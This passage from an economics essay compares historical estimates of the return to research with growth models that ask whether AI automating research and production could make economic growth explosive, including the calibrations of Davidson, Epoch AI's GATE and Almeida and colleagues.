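| 1/3 (Kremer) | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| 0.49 (England before industrialisation) | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.98 |

An exponent of 0.1 is too low for a farming economy. With either of the other two exponents, the change from the pre-industrial return to the modern 0.32 could range from almost nothing to a threefold fall. Even a threefold fall is much smaller than the sixfold gap between the headline figures. This range still depends on the assumption that the fraction of people inventing has always been the same.

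### Jones's simulation from 25,000 BC

Jones dropped that assumption in the 2001 published version of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* In his model, people divide their time between producing goods and looking for ideas, and they spend more of it on ideas when inventors keep a larger share of what their ideas earn. Roodman considers the paper the most thorough attempt to calibrate a model of the Industrial Revolution to historical data.

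Between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century, the yearly number of new ideas in the simulation rises about 110,000-fold. This is the product of three factors:

- 108 from a larger population
- 4 from knowledge spillovers, meaning that earlier ideas help people find new ones
- 245 from greater rewards to inventors.

Rewards therefore contribute more than population does. The population in Jones's data was nearly 500 times its initial size by 1900 and about 1,600 times by 1990, so a factor of 108 also means that ideas rise less than proportionally with population. This implies a λ between roughly 0.6 and 0.8, depending on when the comparison ends.

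An economist who measured research effort by population would have to attribute the factor of 245 from rewards to the exponents. If the 1,600-fold rise in population has to account for both its own factor of 108 and this 245, the estimate of λ rises from about 0.63 to 1.38. Kremer's λ of 1.2, which implies that each person becomes a better inventor as the population grows, could therefore partly reflect growth in the fraction of people who were inventing.

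The simulation shows that population can be a very poor measure of research effort over long periods, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Nobody knows what inventors earned in 25,000 BC, so the figure of 245 comes from fitting a model. The population series is Kremer's, apart from two small changes that let Jones work in steps of 25 years, so the weaknesses of the ancient data carry over into the simulation. If the model has no separate term for other things that made people more inventive, such as schools or printing, the factor for rewards could include their effects.

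### When English productivity began to grow

England has much better records than the world as a whole, at least from the thirteenth century on. Bouscasse and colleagues used them to estimate productivity from wages and population. On a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages, so while productivity stays the same, wages and population move in opposite directions along a single curve. If wages are above that curve for a given population, productivity has risen.

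England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, a period of repeated plagues, and real wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests there was little productivity growth in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Their simple model gives a 60 per cent chance that the first break in the growth rate came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680.

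Other researchers have reached very different results for England. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Their method has the advantage of using wage and population data, which are among the best recorded for the period.

The table compares English growth with the number of potential inventors. Since England used ideas from abroad, the table uses Kremer's figures for world population. The last row gives American TFP growth from the 1930s to the 2000s and population growth from 1930 to 1990.

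| Place and period | Productivity growth (% a decade) | World population growth (% a decade) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1250–1600 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| England, 1600–1800 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| England, 1810–1860 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| United States since the 1930s | 15 | 16.5 | 0.9 |

The ratio has been steady since 1600, and the estimate of zero before then may be consistent with the same ratio. At a ratio of 0.85, productivity would have grown by about 1 per cent a decade, which is within the simple model's 95 per cent range of −1 to 2 per cent for that period. Bouscasse and colleagues make a similar point about Kremer's population data. In their model, those data imply productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is slow enough to be consistent with their own estimate of zero.

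The return to research, r, can change even when the ratio of productivity growth to population growth is steady. In the United States, research effort per person has risen enormously since the 1930s. If it was constant in the earlier periods, the return fell from about 0.8 to roughly 0.3, but if it had been rising since 1600, the return could have been 0.3 all along. Also, the ratio equals r only when growth has settled at its long-run rate, which is unlikely in a century when growth was speeding up.

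Changes in the importance of land make it even harder to compare returns between eras. In the simple model, which keeps the exponent on land fixed, productivity growth jumps from 4 to 19 per cent a decade in 1810. In the full model, which includes capital and allows land to become less important as steam engines replace energy from animals and crops, it rises only from 2 to 5 per cent. So much of the apparent acceleration in technology came from other changes in production. An economist who ignored those changes would infer a rise in the returns to research that may not have happened.

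### Four centuries of British patents

British patent records cover the whole transition. *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Madsen, Ang and Banerjee, 2010) uses them to compare semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian growth theory between 1620 and 2006. In its test, semi-endogenous theory predicts that productivity growth follows growth in patent applications, while Schumpeterian theory predicts that it follows patent applications per worker.

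Growth in patent applications had no significant effect on productivity growth in any of the periods studied, but patents per worker had a significant positive effect in almost all of them. The study concluded that the Schumpeterian theory fits British history and the semi-endogenous theory does not.

Their test of the semi-endogenous theory estimates a coefficient that should be proportional to r, so it provides direct evidence on whether r has been stable. The table shows the percentage change in output per worker associated with a 1 per cent increase in patent applications.

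| Period | Coefficient on patent applications |
|---|---|
| 1620–1850 | 0.05 |
| 1760–1850 | 0.18 |
| 1620–1913 | 0.22 |
| 1760–1913 | −0.11 |
| 1620–2006 | 5.5 |
| 1760–2006 | −0.6 |

Adding the twentieth century to the data from 1620 raises the coefficient 25-fold, while starting the data in 1760 makes it negative. No plausible change in the return to research could produce both results, so these estimates don't show how the return changed over time. It is more likely that the equation is wrong or that patents are a bad measure of research effort. A patent records a successful invention, so it is closer to the output of research than to the input. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that patents were few early in the period and may have varied in quality.

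If the Schumpeterian theory is right, there may be no return r to compare between eras. Patents per worker rose for almost three centuries and levelled off after about 1890, so an unchanging relationship between patents per worker and growth could explain why growth accelerated and later steadied. Population growth held back income per person early on, when farming was a large part of the economy, and mattered less as farming shrank.

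The evidence for this is weaker than Madsen and colleagues suggest, however. The theory predicts that patents rise one for one with the workforce in the long run, but in their estimates a 1 per cent larger workforce goes with between 2.2 and 3.3 per cent more patents. The model also overpredicts how much growth accelerated between 1760–1850 and 1851–1915. It implies that patents per worker added 1.8 percentage points to growth, and that slower population growth and the shrinking role of land added another 1.5. Growth rose by 1.1 points, rather than the 3.3 these add up to.

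### Cheaper access to knowledge

Growth could have sped up because there were more inventors or because production became more land-saving. Each inventor could also have become more productive. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, argues that the Enlightenment increased the amount of useful knowledge and made it easier to find for the people who could apply it.

Much of the knowledge Mokyr has in mind was facts about what worked, such as the right temperature for a vessel or the right fertiliser for a type of soil. Eighteenth-century writers measured, classified and catalogued these facts, often long before anyone could explain them. Mokyr does not claim that scientific theories led directly to most of the early inventions.

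Virginia Postrel's *When Knowledge Was Spread Around, So Was Prosperity* describes how encyclopedias, handbooks and periodicals spread what individual craftsmen knew to anyone who wanted to improve a technique.

Mokyr's claim could describe a change in either θ or φ in the idea production function. If cheaper access makes every researcher more productive by the same proportion at any level of technology, θ rises. A one-time rise in θ speeds up growth for a while and leaves technology permanently higher than it would otherwise have been, but it does not change r. With a β of 3.1, doubling θ eventually raises technology by 25 per cent.

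If access keeps getting easier, θ keeps growing and inflates the measured return, as technology borrowed from other fields does. Centuries of cheaper books and better indexes could therefore look like a high return to research.

The other possibility is that φ rises, because each existing idea becomes more useful for finding the next one. This lowers β and permanently raises r. If λ is 1, for example, a rise in φ from −2.1 to −1 would lower β from 3.1 to 2 and raise r from 0.32 to 0.5. Part of Mokyr's argument fits this possibility better. He thinks that if people had only spread and standardised the best existing techniques, progress would have run into diminishing returns and stopped.

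In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2025) tested the related claim that theoretical and practical knowledge began to reinforce each other in the eighteenth century. Koschnick analyzed about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800, when titles were long enough to serve as short abstracts. A language model trained on historical text was used to score how innovative each work was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge.

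In the early seventeenth century, works that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were no more innovative than others in the same field and year, and were sometimes less innovative. The relationship turned positive around 1740. Koschnick found no such pattern for knowledge from 14 unrelated fields, including poetry, drama and travel writing, so a general change in writing style is less likely to explain the result.

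This supports the idea that existing knowledge became more useful to inventors, but it doesn't provide a value for φ. It compares works published in the same year, so it doesn't measure how the total flow of ideas responded to the total stock. English productivity also probably began rising more than a century before 1740, which is too early for this feedback to explain the start of growth, though it could help explain the faster growth after 1810. Printing is a better candidate for the earlier change, because it had made books much cheaper and literacy more common by the seventeenth century.

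### One return or several

The case for a stable return is that growth can change speed while the return stays the same. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that endogenous growth theory and the demographic transition can together explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies. This explanation does not require λ or φ to change.

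Kremer also objects to explaining the ancient acceleration without any role for population by supposing that φ was about 4 until recently and then fell below 1. He finds it implausible that inventions became less helpful to later inventors just as systematic science was replacing tinkering. This is a good argument against a large fall in φ, but not against the rise that Mokyr's account might involve.

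*Declining research productivity and income inequality* (Madsen, Minniti and Venturini, 2024) finds that research productivity has fallen sharply since 1920. This decline is not evidence that the return changed, because with a constant positive β, research productivity falls whenever technology improves.

Returns may differ between eras if growth came from different sources in each. Mokyr thinks that before 1750, growth came mainly from law, credit and trade, and that technology became the main source only later. If so, dividing early productivity growth by population growth does not measure a return to research. Hanson's growth modes are compatible with this view, since each could have its own parameters. *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* notes that the contribution of science to technology varied between industries as well as over time, so even a single return for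 each era may be too simple.

The evidence is consistent with a stable return across eras, which is the simpler hypothesis, but only if that return is well under 2. A return of about a third can fit both the American data and, with Kremer's exponent on land, roughly exponential population growth before 1700. For the same return to fit the transition between those two periods, the fraction of people looking for ideas must have grown during it.

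That requirement can, in principle, be tested. With a return of 0.32, English productivity growth of 2 per cent a decade requires research effort to grow by about 6 per cent a decade, and productivity growth of 5 per cent requires about 16 per cent. World population grew more slowly, so research effort per person would have had to roughly double between 1600 and 1800 and rise by another two thirds between 1810 and 1860, or about 3.5-fold in total.

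Settling this would require counting how many people were trying to invent things in those centuries, and how much time they spent on it, in England and the countries whose ideas it used. The count would have to include people who failed, whom patent records omit. If effort per person rose about 3.5-fold, the modern return could explain the English acceleration. If it hardly rose, either the return was closer to 0.8 or easier access to knowledge was raising θ. Records from a longer period could separate those two explanations, because a higher return would last, whereas growth would fall relative to research effort once access stopped getting easier.

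## What changes when machines can do research

For most of history, an economy that produced more could feed more people, some of whom invented things. The demographic transition ended this link between output and invention, because people in richer societies had smaller families. Machines that can do research would restore it, since a richer society could buy more of them.

### An input that output can buy

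Davidson made this argument in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether economics ruled out a dramatic effect from AI. He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people reinvest part of what they produce. Until about 1880 labour was accumulable too, because more output led to a larger population. More people produced more ideas, so technology also rose with output.

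Because ideas are nonrival, growth accelerates when output can increase capital, labour and technology together, unless ideas get harder to find very quickly. After 1880, output no longer increased labour. If AI could do every job, total labour would be human labour plus AI labour, and output could increase labour again.

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double in less than three years. No country has sustained growth above about 10 per cent, but Davidson argues that someone in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to rule out the 3 per cent that came later.

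In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 per cent, and said that on another day he might have chosen 15 or 60. The estimate combined a 45 per cent chance that AI could do any remote job by 2080 with a 60 per cent chance that such AI would make growth explosive. The 45 per cent now looks low, because *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) cites a median forecast of 2033 for AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person.

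### Why growth stopped accelerating

The comparison with history works only if growth stopped accelerating because population stopped responding to output. If ideas had instead become much harder to find, machine researchers would face the same difficulty. Davidson checked this by trying values of φ from 0.5 to −2 in several growth models. Throughout this range, growth accelerates if population rises with output, and is steady if population grows at a constant rate regardless of output. He concludes that the change in population mattered more than any change in φ.

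This is convincing for the twentieth century, but less so for the farming era. With Kremer's exponent on land, a return of 0.32 would have been slightly too low for the feedback between people and ideas to accelerate growth.

Twentieth-century growth also puts an upper limit on r. Economies could already invest output in capital, and research spending rose as output grew. In Roodman's model, with population growing independently and an exponent of 0.4 on capital, growth accelerates if r is above 0.6. Growth did not accelerate over the century, so Roodman's long-run return of 1.25 probably does not describe the modern economy. Davidson finds that starting Roodman's data in AD 1000 instead of 10,000 BC gives a φ_A of −1.3, which lowers the return to 0.43.

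### When machines only do research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy in which machines do all the research but people still produce all the goods:

Y = A·L and Ȧ = K·A^φ

L is the constant workforce, K is the capital used in research, and λ is 1. Because the workforce is fixed, output rises only in proportion to technology, and in the long run so does the capital that output pays for. In this model, growth accelerates to a finite-time singularity if φ is above zero, which, with λ at 1, means that r is above 1.

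The condition is the same if nobody buys more hardware and only the software improves. Suppose that a fixed number of chips, H, runs the machine researchers, and that A is the efficiency of their software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so research effort is A·H. Substituting this into the growth-rate equation gives

Ȧ/A = θ·(A·H)^λ·A^(−β) = θ·H^λ·A^(λ−β)

As in any case where effort keeps pace with technology, the growth rate rises only if r is above 1.

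Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, but with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, keeping growth at the same rate would take 8.6 times the original number. Growth therefore falls to less than a quarter of its previous rate. With Kremer's exponents, growth would rise by about half. The relevant return here is the one for software research, which could be very different from the economy-wide figure.

An r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but not a large temporary burst. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips had been doubling about every ten months.

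If automation made research effort ten times as large, technological growth of 1.5 per cent a year would jump to 15 per cent, assuming λ is 1 and β is 3.1. If effort then rose in proportion to technology, growth would fall to about 3.6 per cent within ten years, but technology would have almost doubled by then.

Automating research also raises long-run growth if the population is growing. With population growth of 1 per cent a year and an r of 0.32, replacing human researchers with machines bought with output raises technological growth from 0.32 per cent to r/(1 − r), or about 0.47 per cent.

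### When machines also produce everything

If machines can do every job, output no longer depends on the number of workers:

Y = A·K

K is now the stock of machines, and A is how much each one produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a fraction δ of the old ones wears out each year, the stock grows at

K̇/K = s·A − δ

Suppose that each machine produces goods worth its own cost every year, that its owners reinvest 40 per cent of those goods, and that 10 per cent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 30 per cent a year, so the economy is at Davidson's threshold without any research.

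Improvements in technology raise A, so this growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues first assume that technology improves at a steady rate g, set outside the model. Output then grows at g + s·A − δ, a rate that rises without limit but stays finite at every date. They call this a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for a finite-time singularity.

Now suppose that a constant share of output pays for machine researchers. Research effort is proportional to A·K, and if θ absorbs the constant share,

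Ȧ/A = θ·(A·K)^λ·A^(−β)

Output cannot grow at a constant rate in this model. If it did, research effort would grow at the same rate, and technology at r times that rate. But rising technology increases s·A, so the machines would multiply faster and output growth would change. Growth therefore accelerates for any positive r, provided that people initially build machines faster than the machines wear out. Trammell and Korinek find that this growth is hyperbolic however large β is.

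The return to research now determines how soon growth becomes explosive, not whether it does. If λ is 1 and machines never wear out, technology eventually grows r times as fast as the stock of machines, and output becomes infinite after 1/(r × the initial growth rate of machines) years. The table uses an initial growth rate of 5 per cent a year.

| Return r | Initial output growth (% a year) | Years until output grows by 30% a year | Years until output is infinite |
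|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 163 | 200 |
| 0.32 | 6.6 | 49 | 63 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

In these equations, an r of 0.32 rules out acceleration when machines only do research but allows it when machines also produce everything. Economists who agree on the historical return can therefore still disagree about explosive growth if they expect machines to take over different kinds of work. The results are not forecasts, because the equations leave out limits on energy, materials and the speed of construction.

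### Partial automation

Most plausible futures lie between these two cases. Let α be the exponent on capital in producing goods, and κ (kappa) the exponent on capital in research. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a constant population, growth accelerates if

κ/(1 − α) > β

The table applies this to the β of 3.1 from the American data.

| Exponent on capital in goods, α | Exponent on capital in research, κ | κ/(1 − α) | Does growth accelerate? |
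|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 | No |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 8 | Yes |

The first row uses roughly today's share of income going to capital. The second row shows that fully automating research is not enough to make growth accelerate. In the last row, machines produce all goods and the remaining 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources. Growth then accelerates even though people still do much of the research. At a return this low, automating production matters more than automating research.

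Automating research could still lead to automated production, because finding out how to automate a task is itself research. Davidson considers this the best reply to the argument that ideas are too hard to find for automated research to cause explosive growth. Even a temporary burst of research might last long enough to produce machines that can do everything else.

The condition in the table assumes that enough capital can always make up for a shortage of labour. Aghion and colleagues think it is more realistic to treat tasks as complements, so that the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. They note that computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth.

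In this version of the model, a one-time rise in f, the share of research tasks that machines perform, raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate if φ is below 1. Continuing automation raises the growth rate because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, effective research effort grows 4 percentage points a year faster than the number of researchers. With an r of 0.32, that adds about 1.3 percentage points to technological growth, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

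Natural resources could hold back even a fully automated economy. They currently account for less than 5 per cent of income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a long period of acceleration before resources become the main constraint. If resources are essential, though, output eventually grows only as fast as people find ways to get more out of them. Continued acceleration then again requires an r above 1.

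Continued growth also depends on spending part of output on research. If machines make innovations arrive faster and faster, each one earns money for a shorter time before a rival's innovation replaces it, and firms may stop investing in research that would still benefit others. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which growth stops for this reason. A government could fund the research instead, but r and the growth equations don't determine whether it would.

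### Counting machines as researchers

All these calculations treat a machine researcher as equivalent to a human one. In the idea production function, research effort becomes

R = human researchers + machine researchers

where one machine researcher means enough computing to do one person's work. The exponents stay the same, although economists estimated them from a history in which people did the research. Cunningham and colleagues state a version of this assumption openly. They combine people, AI researchers and computing for experiments into one measure of effort, which lets them use data on human research to predict the effect of AI.

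There is some reason to expect historical estimates of φ to hold when machines do the research. Aghion and colleagues argue that if ideas are getting harder to find because people found the easy ones first, AI might be a better fisherman but "wouldn't change what is in the pond". The argument does not apply to λ, because machines may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

The assumption matters most when machines only do research. With β at 3.1, growth would accelerate only if λ for machines were above 3.1. With λ at 1, growth would accelerate only if β fell below 1. When machines also produce everything, growth would accelerate as long as the return stayed positive, though different exponents would change how soon it became explosive.

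## Growth models calibrated to past research returns

Several groups have used historical returns to calibrate models in which AI takes over only part of the work. Their results range from infinite output within six years to ideas growing by 1.6 per cent a year for ever, although the models at both extremes use values of β from the same study by Bloom and colleagues.

### Software, chips and everything else

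The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues uses those values most fully. It has three research sectors, each with its own idea production function. Software research makes AI algorithms more efficient, chip research makes computing cheaper, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. β is 0.2 for chip research and 3.1 for general research, both from Bloom and colleagues. For software research it is about 1, based on a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues.

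AI workers link the sectors. Their number depends on the stock of computing and the efficiency of the software, so it rises when software improves, chips get cheaper, or a richer economy buys more chips. More AI workers do more of all three kinds of research and produce more goods. Growth becomes explosive if the output of these feedback loops exceeds the input.

To find out when that happens, keep the number of people constant and add 1 per cent more AI workers. If AI performs a share f of the tasks in a sector, that sector's total labour rises by f per cent. With λ at 1, this adds to the number of AI workers in four ways:

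- Better software lets the same chips run f_S/β_S per cent more AI workers.
- Better chips let the same money buy f_H/β_H per cent more computing.
- Output of goods rises by f_Y per cent once buildings and machinery have caught up, and a constant share of output goes to chips.
- General technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent. Output rises by more than that, because it also pays for more capital, so this term has to be divided by labour's share of income, here 0.6.

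Growth explodes if the original 1 per cent leads to more than another 1 per cent:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + f_A/(0.6·β_A) > 1

For other values of λ, the return r replaces 1/β in each term. The condition therefore uses only the ratio of the two exponents, and this ratio is what historical data measure best. The table shows how much each sector contributes if AI does all of that sector's tasks.

| Sector | β | Contribution at full automation |
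|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 |
| Goods production | none | 1 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| Total | | 7.54 |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth explodes once that share exceeds 1/7.54, or 13 per cent. If AI works only in software and chip research, the contributions add up to 6, so the threshold is 1/6, or 17 per cent. For chip research alone, the threshold is 20 per cent. These match the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report.

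In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating a task in producing final goods. The contributions in the table give a ratio of five. The ratio is close to ten only when chip research is compared with general research.

Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double long-run growth. By the arithmetic above, automating 12 per cent would make it about nine times as fast.

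The low thresholds also depend on how the model combines people and AI. With f at 13 per cent, each tenfold increase in AI workers raises a sector's total labour by 35 per cent, however many there already are, so the tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that fast enough automation of new tasks could offset them.

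### Changing the historical numbers

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total in the table, so the 13 per cent threshold depends mainly on the β for chips. The next table shows the threshold for equal automation in every sector under different returns.

| Change | Total contribution | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 13% |
| Return of 2 in general research, as in Kremer | 10.3 | 10% |
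| β of 3.1 in software | 6.9 | 15% |
| β of 0.4 in chips | 5.0 | 20% |
| β of 1 in chips | 3.5 | 28% |
| β of 3.1 in chips | 2.9 | 35% |
| β of 3.1 in all three research sectors | 2.2 | 46% |

Using Kremer's estimate of research returns instead of the modern American one lowers the threshold only from 13 to 10 per cent, because general research contributes little to the total.

With a β of 3.1 everywhere, growth can still explode, but only if AI does almost half of all tasks. Fully automating software and chip research would no longer be enough, since their contributions would total only 0.65. Fully automating all three kinds of research would bring the total to 1.18, which is just enough, even if people still produced all the goods. This requirement is weaker than in models with a single research sector because research here also makes AI workers cheaper.

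A β of 3.1 for chips is much too pessimistic as a description of the past. The estimate of 0.2 comes from counting transistors, but computing per dollar is a better measure for AI workers, because twice the computing runs twice as many copies of the same software. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar has recently grown by 27.5 per cent a year. If chip research effort grows by 6.8 per cent a year, as it did between 1971 and 2014, that implies a β of about 0.25 and a threshold of 15 per cent.

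Whether chips can keep improving at this rate matters more. If chip technology reached a physical limit, its contribution would fall to zero and the threshold would rise to 39 per cent. A β estimated from fifty years of steady progress does not indicate whether such a limit is approaching.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. Output becomes infinite within six years.

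In this case, software contributes 1 and everything else contributes 0.33, so the total is 1.33, above the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion. Because three quarters of the total comes from software, the result depends mostly on the β for software. If that β were above about 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall below 1 and the model would no longer produce an explosion. With a β of 3.1 for software, the total would be 0.65. Raising the β for chips to 3.1 instead would leave the total at 1.09, still enough for an explosion, though a slower one.

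Davidson and colleagues note that output could take many decades to diverge if the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold. The six years also reflect how fast AI was already improving, because the simulation is calibrated to recent trends. The stock of AI computing had doubled every seven months since 2022, and better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to train a model of given ability by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing (computing adjusted for better software) by about ten each year.

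Under the formula for a finite-time singularity, growth that starts at a factor of ten a year reaches infinity in six years with a scale exponent B of only 0.07, while an economy that starts at 3 per cent a year with the same B takes more than 400 years. So the return to research determines whether the simulated economy explodes, and the speed of recent AI progress is much of the reason it explodes so soon. Some of that speed comes from companies spending more on chips every year, which they can't do indefinitely at the present pace.

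Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks. It also starts when AI can already do all software research, so the six years don't include the time needed to reach that point.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson tried to answer that question with an earlier model, described in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. In the model, automation depends on effective compute, and AI systems trained with more of it can do more tasks. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, explains that automation raises output, and therefore investment in AI, and also speeds up the research that makes computing cheaper.

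Davidson's main result is an estimate of the time between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

The model uses historical returns for hardware and software. Davidson estimated a hardware return of 5.2 from the progress of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, almost the same as the 5 implied by Bloom and colleagues' β for chips. The default software return is 1.25. When AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if this return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

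The table shows what happens in that software-only case when software becomes ten times as efficient. It uses a λ of 0.4, estimated from the development of the chess program Stockfish.

| Return to software research | β | Speed of progress after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 times the original |
| 1.25 (default) | 0.32 | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 1.7 times |

A return of 0.8 and a return of 1.25 would be hard to tell apart with a few decades of data, but progress slows with the first and accelerates with the second. The difference emerges gradually, and even after a tenfold improvement, software progress in the two cases differs by a factor of only 1.5. Over three years, the amount of extra computing needed to go from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating all of them could easily matter more than the exact return.

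In Davidson's model, AI workers can also achieve less without physical equipment than in the 2026 model. If technology and physical capital stay constant, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. He therefore considers the model more reliable for forecasting AI's abilities than for forecasting AI's effect on the economy. The model's economic results also leave out several possible delays, such as regulation.

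### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) combines the same view of automation with a model of how much society would choose to invest. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and spending on chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over time.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), takes the hardware return of 5.2 from Davidson and the software return of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. But both describe the effect of more researchers, and research effort in GATE is money. The paper assumes that 1 per cent more spending produces only about 0.35 per cent more research labour, and lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 to allow for this. It leaves β unchanged (writing it as φ), so the returns that the model actually uses are much lower than the ones it cites:

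| | β | Return to researchers | Return to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.077 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Software | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.44 |

Doubling the number of software researchers would eventually make software about 2.4 times as efficient, but doubling spending on software research would make it only 1.35 times as efficient. The lower figure reflects an adjustment that is reasonable for a sudden rise in spending, which would push up wages because few people have the right skills. Over twenty years, universities could train more of them, and AI could do some of the work. The paper's upper value for the adjustment is 1, at which doubling spending would have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers.

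This choice affects the results more than the disagreement over the hardware return. GATE predicts that investment in computing could rise about 50-fold. If research spending rose by the same factor, research would at first progress 1.7 times as fast with a λ of 0.14 and 4.8 times as fast with a λ of 0.4. The paper's range for the hardware return is 4.3 to 7.1, and at constant spending, a tenfold improvement in chips would slow further progress by 19 per cent at the bottom of that range and 12 per cent at the top.

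GATE includes physical limits, so nothing in the model can become infinite, whatever the returns. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times as cost-effective as at the start, and progress slows as they approach that limit. The limit for software is largely a guess, ranging from 50 to 100 million times the 2025 level.

GATE also holds total factor productivity constant. In the model, AI does more and more of the work that people do now, but it makes no discoveries outside computing, such as in medicine or materials. The model therefore doesn't use the economy-wide β of 3.1, and the acceleration comes from adding digital workers.

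Epoch AI reports growth of about 6 to 60 per cent a year during the period of automation, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3 per cent. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the model has enough effective computing within two decades to automate most tasks. The result is not very sensitive to research returns because the planner can also buy more chips and because the model assumes that enough computing will eventually automate any task.

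The planner's heavy investment in chips is also the least believable part of GATE. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes a fifth of world output to AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to the Stargate project. The economists hosting the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out the default forecast of 23 per cent world growth in 2027.

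Epoch AI interprets the investment figure partly as a sign that the world is spending too little on AI. The figure could equally result from the planner knowing things that real investors don't. In the basic version of GATE, the planner is certain that full automation is possible and knows how much computing it will take. Optional settings add uncertainty and research whose benefits go to other firms, and both reduce investment. Epoch AI describes the model's quantitative predictions as much less reliable than its general patterns.

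### A calibration without an explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) used some of the same historical numbers and concluded that a growth explosion is not imminent. Their main model has two kinds of knowledge, general and AI, and each makes researchers working on the other more productive.

They set λ to 0.8 in both sectors. For general knowledge they use Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1, and for AI they use 0.4, from the estimates for the semiconductor industry. The returns are therefore 0.26 for general research and 2 for AI research.

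If AI knowledge rises by 1 per cent, general knowledge eventually rises by 0.26 per cent, which raises AI knowledge by another 0.52 per cent. Each later round adds about half as much as the one before, so the effect dies out. Growth explodes only if the product of the two returns, here 0.52, is above 1.

If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, growth in general knowledge settles at 1.6 per cent and growth in AI knowledge at 5.2 per cent. If the number of researchers instead falls by 1 per cent a year, Almeida and colleagues report growth of −1.6 and −5.2 per cent. Those negative rates can't be right, because the equations only add knowledge, so growth would fall towards zero without becoming negative.

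The result with a growing workforce is correct, but it is close to the threshold between steady and explosive growth. If the β for AI were 0.2, the value that the 2026 model uses for chips, the return to AI research would be 4 and the product would be 1.03. Growth is steady if β is just above 0.2 and explosive if it is just below.

That alone does not explain the disagreement with the 2026 model, because the 2026 model uses a higher β for software than Almeida and colleagues use for AI. The more important difference is that AI does not help with AI research in Almeida and colleagues' model. If it made AI researchers more productive, as it does for general researchers, the exponent on existing AI knowledge would rise by 0.8. Subtracting this from the β of 0.4 gives a net β of −0.4, so each advance in AI would make the next one easier.

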